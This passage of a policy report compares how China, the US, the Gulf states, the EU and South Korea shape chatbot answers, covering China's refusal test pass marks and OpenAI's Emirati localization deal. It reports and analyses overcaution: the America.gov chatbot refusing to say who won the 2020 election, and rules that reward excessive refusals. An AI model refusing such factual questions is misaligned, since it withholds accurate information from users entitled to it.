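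The ban on harming the nation's image is probably the hardest to apply. The rules list false information separately, so even an accurate answer could break the ban if it made China look bad. If the jailed journalist's case had happened in China, a correct account of the deaths in the state hospital or of her lawyers' objections to the trial might break it.

The agencies relaxed the accuracy requirement but made no similar concession for political content. An earlier draft required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", a standard the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought chatbots might never meet. The final version requires only effective measures to make answers more accurate.

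The Measures also hold a company responsible for its chatbot's answers as their producer. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a company that commits a crime can be prosecuted. No article sets a penalty for refusing a legitimate question, so the Measures alone would encourage excessive refusals.

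### Thirty-one risks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned the Measures into tests that a company can run. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the same pass marks. The standard is recommended, not legally binding, but it is partly meant to support the filing process through which chatbots gain approval. Some of the companies that take the tests helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

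The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, and they closely follow the bans in the Measures. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, such as their privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. Many of these risks would be uncontroversial in a democracy, but the tests focus most on the core-values risks.

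The rules first restrict the text used to train a model. A company must check a sample from each source, such as a website, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not use the source. For example, if 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed China's image, the company could not use any of the newspaper's articles, including its football reports and recipes.

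The company must then filter everything it has collected. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must pass, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must pass. Chinese state media should pass these checks easily, so the rules probably add to the influence of official text that Waight and colleagues measured.

The 2025 version dropped two stricter clauses from 2024. One barred companies from training on information that China blocks online. The other required companies using someone else's model to choose one that had already completed filing, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models. Without the second clause, a company may be able to retrain a foreign open-weight model until it passes.

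The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for the other risks. Companies should update the list at least once a week. If a service runs on the user's phone, the phone must also check answers against a keyword list, keep a log and download updates when it is online.

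Companies must check users' questions too, and suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. In 2024 the limit was three times in a row or five times in a day. The current standard lets each company set its own limit, which it must announce to users.

### What a model has to score

Companies write three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. The standard sets minimum sizes for the banks and for the random samples testers draw from them.

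| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark | Errors allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | 100 unsafe answers |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answers |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals |

The 90% in the first test applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass just by adding filters to an unrestricted model. This may help explain why the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 still gives official statements about Taiwan.

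Suppose a company tests its model on 300 questions that it should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them, or 285, so it can answer up to 15 and still pass. If it answers 16, its refusal rate is 94.7% and it fails. All 300 count equally, so an answer that questions one-party rule lowers the rate by the same amount as an offensive joke about an ethnic group.

Luck also affects the result. A model that refuses 95% of such questions in the long run would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen ones slightly more than half the time. One that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time, so a careful company will aim above the pass mark. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends at least 97% because, it says, provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does.

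### Questions a model must answer

The standard also limits refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it is supposed to refuse. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover 13 subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine are about China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

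This test counts only refusals, so a model that answered a question about the one-party system with sharp criticism would pass. But that answer could fail the separate safety test, which covers harm to the nation's image and threats to social stability. To do well on both, a model has to discuss China's political system readily without offending the government. The 2024 document included a more direct instruction for companies to guide their models towards "positive" content, but the current standard omits it.

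The company decides which bank each question belongs in. A general question about Chinese courts is about the political system, so the model should answer it. A question about whether a particular journalist had a fair trial could go in the bank of questions it should refuse. A model trained for both tests might describe the courts approvingly and refuse to discuss the journalist's case. Or it might answer a question about her with the general description, as DeepSeek did when Reporters Without Borders asked about Zhang Zhan.

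### How filing works in practice

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that this category generally includes every chatbot open to the public.

A company usually begins by registering its algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then submits its safety assessment, keyword list, test questions and rules for labelling training data. It also gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, test accounts so that officials can try the model before release. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck at this stage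 for a long time. The CAC does not publish its questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus mainly on political and other forbidden content.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators run the process more like a licensing system, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The interviews support Sheehan on the main point, since officials can test a chatbot before its release and keep it offline. But the lawyers disagreed on other matters, including whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

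Companies often prepare far more questions than the standard requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, at least ten times the standard's minimum. About half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. NetEase recommended a smaller bank of 5,000 to 10,000 safety questions, so requirements may have differed between provinces.

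By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, built on models that had already completed filing, had gone through a simpler local registration. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filing has also become faster, at least in Beijing, where officials offer companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). These figures don't show how strict the regulators are, because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

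Each application must display the name and filing number of its model. It must also label AI-generated content, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Users can learn from these notices which model wrote an answer, but not whether the company's training or filters removed anything from it.

Since 15 July 2026, separate measures have governed chatbots that act like human companions. Article 8 of the measures restricts what these chatbots may generate, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes an earlier draft that would have required training data in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture". People may tell a companion chatbot things they would not tell an ordinary assistant, so political limits on its answers could affect very private conversations.

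### The official case and the criticism

The Measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organizations. Under the Measures, regulation is meant to be "tolerant and cautious" and to give development and security equal weight. Some of the rules fit this description. The Measures exempt research and internal business use that doesn't reach the public. The standard generally requires companies to get people's consent to train on their personal information. It also requires companies to let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, for example within four clicks.

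Critics think political control matters more. The Carnegie Endowment calls information control a central goal of China's AI regulations, and *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) attributes the tough rules to fear that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The standard supports this view. Its minimum requirements for keywords and forbidden questions cover only core-values and discrimination risks, and leave out dangerous medical advice. The 2025 version also omits the 2024 document's warning about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons.

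National security is a reasonable ground for banning some content, such as incitement to terrorism. It is a much weaker ground for banning answers that harm the nation's image, because that standard doesn't distinguish a threat to the country from embarrassment for its government. A company that could lose its service for misjudging an answer will probably judge answers the way it expects officials to.

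Critics also say the rules burden Chinese companies. The headline of the 2024 Wall Street Journal report warned that the state risked "strangling" AI. The increase in filings makes this look too pessimistic, although the industry might have grown faster with fewer restrictions. In 2024, Alibaba asked for looser limits on training data and suggested shifting more of the restrictions to outputs, which would give models more to learn from without making their answers any freer.

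The tests are also easier to pass than they look, because companies write and mark their own and the standard does not require them to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies may hide unsuitable training data from regulators. The CAC's own tests, the filters and the staff who monitor the service after its release partly make up for these weaknesses.

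### Private services under the same rules

The Measures bind any organization or individual that provides generative AI to the public in mainland China, including those that supply a model through another company's application. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple has completed filing for its AI service and added iPads and laptops in November 2026. The CAC can have a service from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules.

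The political requirements may soon cover more than AI. In July 2026, Xinhua published a draft revision of the general rules for online services. It would require every service to uphold the Party's leadership and follow the core socialist values, and their staff to keep to the correct political direction.

The Chinese government can therefore influence what commercial chatbots tell the public without buying anyone a subscription. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that 602 million people in China used generative AI as of December 2025. Malta, by contrast, pays for its citizens' assistant but has no known right to test or reject the model. A small country could copy China's standard, but a foreign supplier might leave rather than retrain its model for so few customers. China can enforce its rules because it has a huge market, many domestic suppliers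 and the means to block foreign services.

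## Output rules in other countries

China's regulators can keep a chatbot offline until they are satisfied with its answers. Governments elsewhere have influenced answers through general laws on speech and AI, conditions in their contracts with suppliers, and public criticism. Only some of these rules are clear enough for a supplier to follow with confidence. The public can't always read them, and users can rarely appeal.

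### Laws on speech and on AI

A government that already punishes certain kinds of speech may not need a special rule for chatbots. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, the United Arab Emirates passed a law on rumours and cybercrime that made it an offence to spread false news online, or reports that contradict official announcements. The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals.

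Lawmakers wrote these laws with people in mind, so it is unclear whether a court would blame the supplier, the operator or the user for a chatbot's answer. A supplier with staff in the country has a strong reason to avoid a court case. If a government with a law like the Emirati one announced that the jailed journalist had invented the deaths in the state hospital, an assistant that reported her evidence would contradict an official announcement, even if the evidence was good. Even without a request from an official, the safest answer for the supplier would leave the evidence out.

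The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates risk and transparency without prescribing a viewpoint, so it applies equally to an assistant that favours the government and one that favours the opposition. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also places stricter duties on systems intended to influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. Malta is a member of the EU, so the act covers its programme whatever the confidential agreement with OpenAI contains.

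South Korea has an official but non-binding list of values for AI. *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026) describes the draft that the science ministry presented in August, its first revision of the list in six years. The draft names three values (human dignity, the public good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and, under them, seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusion, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministry added accountability after receiving 116 written comments on an earlier draft. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) reports that a meeting of ministers approved the final version on 24 August.

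Few people would object to these values, but they don't settle many conflicts. If someone asked an assistant to assess the president's economic policy, a company could cite transparency as a reason to answer or reliability as a reason to refuse. China's core socialist values are just as broad, but specific bans and tests back them up.

### What the American government requires of its suppliers

The United States sets its conditions through purchasing. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles.

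The order sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

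Under this exception, a supplier can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a model may make political judgments if the supplier is open about them.

The order's opening section is more partisan than its principles. It calls DEI "pervasive and destructive" and criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Those pictures were inaccurate, and a truth-seeking rule could reasonably prohibit them. But all three of the order's examples concern race or gender, and none involves a bias that conservatives might like. Read literally, the neutrality principle would also cover xAI's July 2025 prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, though xAI might reply that it publishes its prompts. A supplier that read the whole order would still have a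 good idea of which slant the government was looking for.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum by OMB's director, Vought (2025), repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) applied the requirement to its own purchasing in a letter that May.

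Agencies must request some basic documents from each supplier, including its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. They must also make sure users can report answers that break the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, it can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also request details of any changes the supplier made to comply with another government's rules. For instance, if OpenAI adapted a model to Emirati law, an American agency thinking of buying that model could find out how. The memorandum does not require anyone to make these documents public.

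The memorandum lets each agency decide whether a model is neutral enough, rather than setting a pass mark as China's standard does. A supplier that refuses to correct a problem can lose its contract, and under the order it must then also pay for taking the model out of service. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

The rules do not cover models that companies sell to private customers. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The memorandum also exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. It exempts national security systems too, but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. Otherwise it applies to any language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. If a federal agency bought every American a year of ChatGPT, as Malta did for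 people who finished its course, the two principles would apply to the answers those Americans received.

### A softer contract with more discretion

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has also written a contract clause for AI. The June 2026 draft prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" and listed ways a supplier might introduce it, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government could test a model without warning on its own benchmarks, and had to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against the supplier.

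In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies that objected to parts of the draft, and that some complaints were about the "unbiased AI principles".

The final version is less strict for suppliers. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. Any liability for the cost of removing a model after a termination for cause is limited to 25% of the affected order's value.

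However, the government kept broad powers. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. A supplier therefore can't know in advance which answers might lose it business, and a cautious one will avoid anything officials could consider ideological. China's rules encourage the same caution, but a company there can lose its right to serve the public rather than only a customer, as in the US.

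The clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and a formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. It would therefore also override a supplier's public promises about political answers if they conflicted with it.

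### America.gov and the 2020 election

The American government opened a public chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, while GSA was still finishing the clause. GSA runs the chatbot, which uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions by drawing on about 29,000 government websites, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. It is meant to help people find public services, so it is closer to Poland's official chatbot than to ChatGPT. But people asked it about politics on the first day.

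Associated Press reporters found that the America.gov chatbot contradicted several of Trump's statements (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It said it had found no official evidence of fraud that changed the 2020 election result, and it attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the answers began to change. The chatbot then declined to discuss the election, saying it could not answer "political questions", and gave the same reply when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

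The next morning, some users received refusals and others got full answers. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer when she asked who had won, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had. Later that day she was getting answers again. The reporting doesn't establish that the White House was responsible for the refusals, although a headline on the AP story blamed it. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that such questions may be close to the point where a model refuses a topic as too political, so that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain the refusals, but said that instructions meant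 to please the president could too. GSA did not immediately reply to questions about the limits on what the site's chatbot will answer.

The memorandum very probably applies to America.gov, because GSA is a federal agency and the exemption for free open-source models is unlikely to cover Gemini or the current version of Grok. Contracts signed since December 2025 must include the principles, and GSA should have added them to older contracts where it could. The new clause is less certain to apply because it took effect almost three weeks after the launch, but officials may add it to existing contracts.

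Even if both principles apply, they would do little about the refusals, because neither limits how often a model may refuse. A truthful model should be able to state a fact such as an election result, but refusing to state it is not a false statement. China's standard is more demanding on this point because it does set a limit on refusals.

The rules also fit a case like this poorly, because they restrict what developers build into a model, while the agency that runs a chatbot can write its own system prompt. If GSA told the chatbot to avoid the 2020 election, GSA would have to enforce the principles against itself, supervised by the president's budget office. The order gives citizens no right that they could enforce in court.

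The refusals may have lasted less than two days, and anyone could use another chatbot or read a newspaper. Such refusals will matter more from early 2027, when America.gov is due to handle applications for services such as Medicare. People will then have to use the site for other reasons, as many South Koreans will use their government's.

### Pressure without a rule

Politicians can also criticize a company's answers without passing a law or signing a contract. Trump's 2025 order disclaimed control over private products. But when he signed it, he encouraged all American companies to join the government in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

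Vice President JD Vance went further in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, weeks after his party lost the midterm elections. He argued that the people behind nearly every influential model except Elon Musk's were extremely secular and progressive, and warned that they would filter every answer through their own worldview unless they were accountable to the American people. 유 (2026) reports in *밴스 美 부통령 "일론 머스크 빼곤 다 좌파 편향"* that he singled out Anthropic's Claude over a case in which someone had modified a home security system so that it wouldn't report an intruder's race or sex.

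Vance also argued that whose orders these machines follow matters more than what they can do. This is a fair concern, since a few companies, which voters didn't choose, set the opinions of widely used assistants. But Vance exempted the developer whose public changes to a chatbot's politics are the best documented, and whose model helps to run America.gov. A company that wanted to avoid another such speech would have no written rule to follow and could only try to work out which answers had annoyed him.

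There is no sign yet that any supplier has changed its model's answers in response to Vance. If one did, outsiders would have trouble proving it, because the company could describe the change, perhaps accurately, as an ordinary correction of bias. A federal supplier has more reason to listen to him than other companies do, because the GSA clause lets the government suspend its model at any time.

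### Should South Korea's assistant discuss the president?

On the same day as Vance's speech, the South Korean legislator Lee Jun-seok, of the opposition Reform Party, called for the national assistant to apply the lowest level of guardrails to political and social questions. He had met all three consortia building it. *이준석 "정치서 입 닫는 AI, 중국으로 충분…눈치 볼 이유 없다"* (이, 2026) reports that the companies had talked to him about "moderate" guardrails.

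Lee was therefore responding to the suppliers' plans, not to a published government rule. He understood that the government had never given them guidance on guardrails, and concluded that they had no reason to worry about its reaction. He predicted that journalists and students would begin by asking the assistant to assess President Lee Jae-myung's economic policy, and that if it replied that it could not answer, that reply would decide what people thought of the whole project. He added that China already had AI that avoided politics and that no more was needed.

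He also argued that answering freely would serve the companies' interests, because they would not have to decide how much political discussion is moderate. A supplier that makes that decision has to choose a standard it never wanted to set, and both sides will then attack it for the choice.

This is only partly convincing. An assistant that answers every political question still has to choose which facts to include, and post-training influences that choice. If it praised the president's economic record, the opposition would call it state propaganda, and if it criticized him, his supporters would ask why public money had paid for it. The companies can't avoid the controversy by removing the guardrails. But they can handle it better by setting out growth, prices and the main criticisms than by refusing to answer, because readers can then check the figures and see what is in dispute.

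Lee's test would also miss the more serious problem, a smooth answer that leaves out the president's failures. The test would catch a refusal, but the companies have a strong reason to prevent one, because it would embarrass them on launch day.

Suppliers depend on the ministry's support, so they are not free to ignore it even when it gives no guidance. A company that doesn't know what the ministry wants may be more cautious than one clearly told to answer. If the ministry published a short statement that it expected factual answers about the government, including unfavourable ones, suppliers could no longer use its silence as an excuse.

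The ministry has been more specific about harm to users. In October, the legislator Kim Jang-gyeom raised the case of someone who loses money because the assistant explains the basic pension wrongly. He asked who would be responsible, since several companies and models contribute to each service. In a written answer reported in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (서, 2026), the ministry said it plans to discuss terms of service that would require companies to receive complaints, investigate them and deal with compensation. It is also considering letting users see or obtain the records they need to prove harm. Kim wants the law to guarantee this access.

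Such records could also help in a political dispute, especially if they showed which model wrote an answer. But the procedure is for people who have suffered a loss, and someone who received a one-sided account of a trial would have trouble showing that she had.

### Who can read the rules, and who can appeal

| Rule | How precise it is | What the public can read | Who can contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
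| Emirati and Saudi speech laws | Broad offences, such as harming public order | The laws | A defendant, in a criminal court |
| EU AI Act | Detailed duties, with no preferred viewpoint | The act and summaries of training content | Companies in court; users can complain to a regulator |
| US purchasing rules | General principles with no pass mark | The order, the memorandum and the clause, but not necessarily the government's tests | A supplier, through a contract dispute |
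| South Korea's ethics principles | Broad values | The principles | Nobody, since they are not binding |
| Pressure from politicians | Undefined | Speeches, but not private conversations | Nobody |

A more precise rule does not necessarily give users more freedom. China's standard is more exact than anything in the table, but it requires models to refuse some political questions. The American principles are vague, yet they let private companies sell models that give almost any answer. Precision mainly helps suppliers, who do not have to guess how to comply and therefore have less reason to refuse harmless questions.

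Being able to appeal matters more to users, and even the EU's law gives them little help with that. A Maltese subscriber could complain to a regulator if a chatbot pretended to be human. But a chatbot that described the journalist's trial accurately and left out her lawyers' objections would probably break no rule in the act, so the regulator would have nothing to enforce.

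## What AI companies agree to change for governments

A government can also privately ask a supplier for changes and offer something in return. The best-documented example involves OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy with strict speech laws and abundant money and energy.

### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The details were still unsettled, so content restrictions were only a possibility. His anonymous source described the political line the UAE hoped for, which doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it.

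G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and he leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. G42 would therefore not be a neutral partner if the two companies disagreed about how OpenAI's assistant should answer a question on Emirati politics.

OpenAI also has financial ties to G42. In October 2025, MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in a secondary sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The money went to the existing shareholders who sold, so the purchase did not fund OpenAI directly. The shares give MGX an interest in OpenAI's success, but not necessarily a say in its products. Future investment may matter more. When Albergotti wrote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion, and Albergotti thought Abu Dhabi might be crucial.

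The data-centre plans of the UAE and the United States are also linked. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

This was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI launched to spread "democratic AI". OpenAI defined that term to include "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", so a monarchy was an odd first partner. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company wanted to protect individual freedoms but would not offer every country the same arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* said one of the big questions was how much customization OpenAI would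 allow, because countries were also considering Chinese systems.

OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi has grown since February, but public announcements mostly concern administration and business. On 10 February the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to use AI in back-office work, starting with procurement and staff management. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official said in November that the government's partnership with OpenAI had begun early in the year.

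On 2 November OpenAI's Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who then watched the signing of four agreements, described in *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a report by the state news agency WAM. Under the first, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules. The second brings the models to ADNOC, the national oil company, and the third to Mubadala, a sovereign investor. The fourth is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread the technology through government, business and education. Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government, but Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that the government project so far consists of one pilot, on food imports.

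WAM does not mention the adapted ChatGPT, and there is no public sign that it has launched. Officials may already be using it, or the project may have changed or ended. The five-year agreement could eventually bring an adapted model into Emirati schools, where it would reach people who do not work for the state.

### What OpenAI promises users of ChatGPT

OpenAI published its localization policy on the day Albergotti's report appeared. Its officials had already spoken to him, so the company may have wanted to publish its own account at the same time.

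Some of the policy's promises cover every use of OpenAI's models, but those about the content of political answers cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, OpenAI promises that localization will not alter the balance of facts and that it will show a notice where the law requires it to remove something. It also promises to identify anything it adds, so it would have to label an official statement about a court case if it inserted one.

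Suppose a law banned any account of the closed hearing in the jailed journalist's trial. ChatGPT could leave out what happened there, but it would have to tell the citizen that it had removed information about the proceedings for legal reasons, so she would at least know what to look for elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, makes an exception to the promise about localization for "legal compliance". Read together, the two documents allow a law to remove facts from a ChatGPT answer as long as the user is told. They do not cover a law that also bans telling the user, which would force OpenAI to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the product.

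The notice may also be difficult to produce. A filter that removes a passage can insert a notice in its place, but OpenAI localizes its models through post-training. A model that has learned to describe trials without the defence's objections may leave them out without triggering a notice. OpenAI would also have to train the model to disclose such omissions and test whether it did so reliably.

OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, its hidden instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity. This would rule out a secret instruction to praise the Emirati government. But the promise again covers only "first-party deployments", the products that OpenAI runs itself.

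### When the government runs the service

These promises do not cover a government-run version. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require developers who build on its models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer principles. The citizen's protection therefore depends on the type of product, not on whether the state pays for it.

| Arrangement | Example | Promises on balance and notices |
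|---|---|---|
| OpenAI provides ChatGPT to individuals | The subscriptions Malta pays for | Binding on OpenAI |
| An organization manages ChatGPT accounts for its members | A ministry's accounts for its staff | Encouraged, not required |
| A government or its contractor builds a service on OpenAI's models | A national chatbot that G42 might run | Encouraged, not required |

The Emirati version would belong in the second or third row, depending on who ran it. Estonia's version for students, which the policy presents as an example of localization, is part of ChatGPT Edu, so it probably belongs in the second row. OpenAI's offer to governments of "customized ChatGPT to citizens" could belong in the first or third row. The promises would apply to citizens if OpenAI ran the service, but they might not if a ministry put the same model in its own app.

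OpenAI also ranks the developer of a service above its users. Its models should follow OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In a national app built on OpenAI's models, the government or its contractor is the developer and the citizen is the user. If the government told the assistant not to discuss criticism of court judgments and a citizen asked for the objections to the journalist's trial, the model should follow the government's instruction unless one of OpenAI's higher rules prevented it.

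OpenAI justifies giving developers this freedom on commercial grounds, as it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to be "less competitive in an open market". This is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, because annoyed customers can go elsewhere. It is much less reasonable for a national assistant that is free, handles official business and may face no foreign competition if the government blocks foreign rivals.

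The company adds that users can always turn to its own consumer products. In the UAE, where the global ChatGPT is due to remain available, this protects people who compare it with a government version. But when Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to uncensored news, most did not read it, and people may be just as slow to check a national assistant against ChatGPT.

### What the red lines still forbid

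OpenAI promises to keep to what it calls "red lines" in every deployment, which would include a government-run version. It says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", undermining human autonomy and "eroding participation in civic processes", and commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

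These rules would clearly forbid a government from using the assistant to search everyone's conversations for opponents. They would probably also forbid an assistant that gave people false information about how to vote. A slanted account of the journalist's trial is harder to classify. Someone could call it manipulation if millions of people received it, but the government could say it was just explaining a court's decision. OpenAI would have to decide, because the policy doesn't provide for outside review.

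It would matter how many people used the chatbot and in what role. A chatbot that helped Emirati officials write speeches in line with government policy would probably cross no red line, because those officials already speak for the government. If the government gave the same chatbot to everyone as a source of news, that would come much closer to manipulation at scale. OpenAI's statement that the version was for government use therefore matters, as does whether the version stays limited to that use.

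OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines had not changed and the order of authority had barely changed. However, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of its highest rules. In a country where contradicting an official announcement can be a crime, that emphasis could conflict with giving a full answer. OpenAI also built the new version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. When the ministry and the citizen have different intentions, the order of authority still determines which one the model follows.

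Other suppliers have made different kinds of commitments. In its dispute with the American military, Anthropic defended limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Those limits restrict what a government may do with Claude, but they would not stop a government from asking for a slanted account of a trial. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which helps outsiders notice a change but does not oblige the company to refuse one.

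### What each side can offer or refuse

The UAE can offer OpenAI far more than Malta can, including investment, large corporate customers, energy and a site for a one-gigawatt cluster. Altman named energy as one of OpenAI's constraints when he discussed the ADNOC agreement, according to Free Press Journal.

These interests overlap because G42's subsidiary Inception42 is a party to three of the four November agreements, including the ones with ADNOC and Mubadala. If OpenAI refused a request from G42 about political answers, it might put all three agreements at risk. A supplier can recognize that risk without being threatened, and there is no evidence that anyone has made such a threat.

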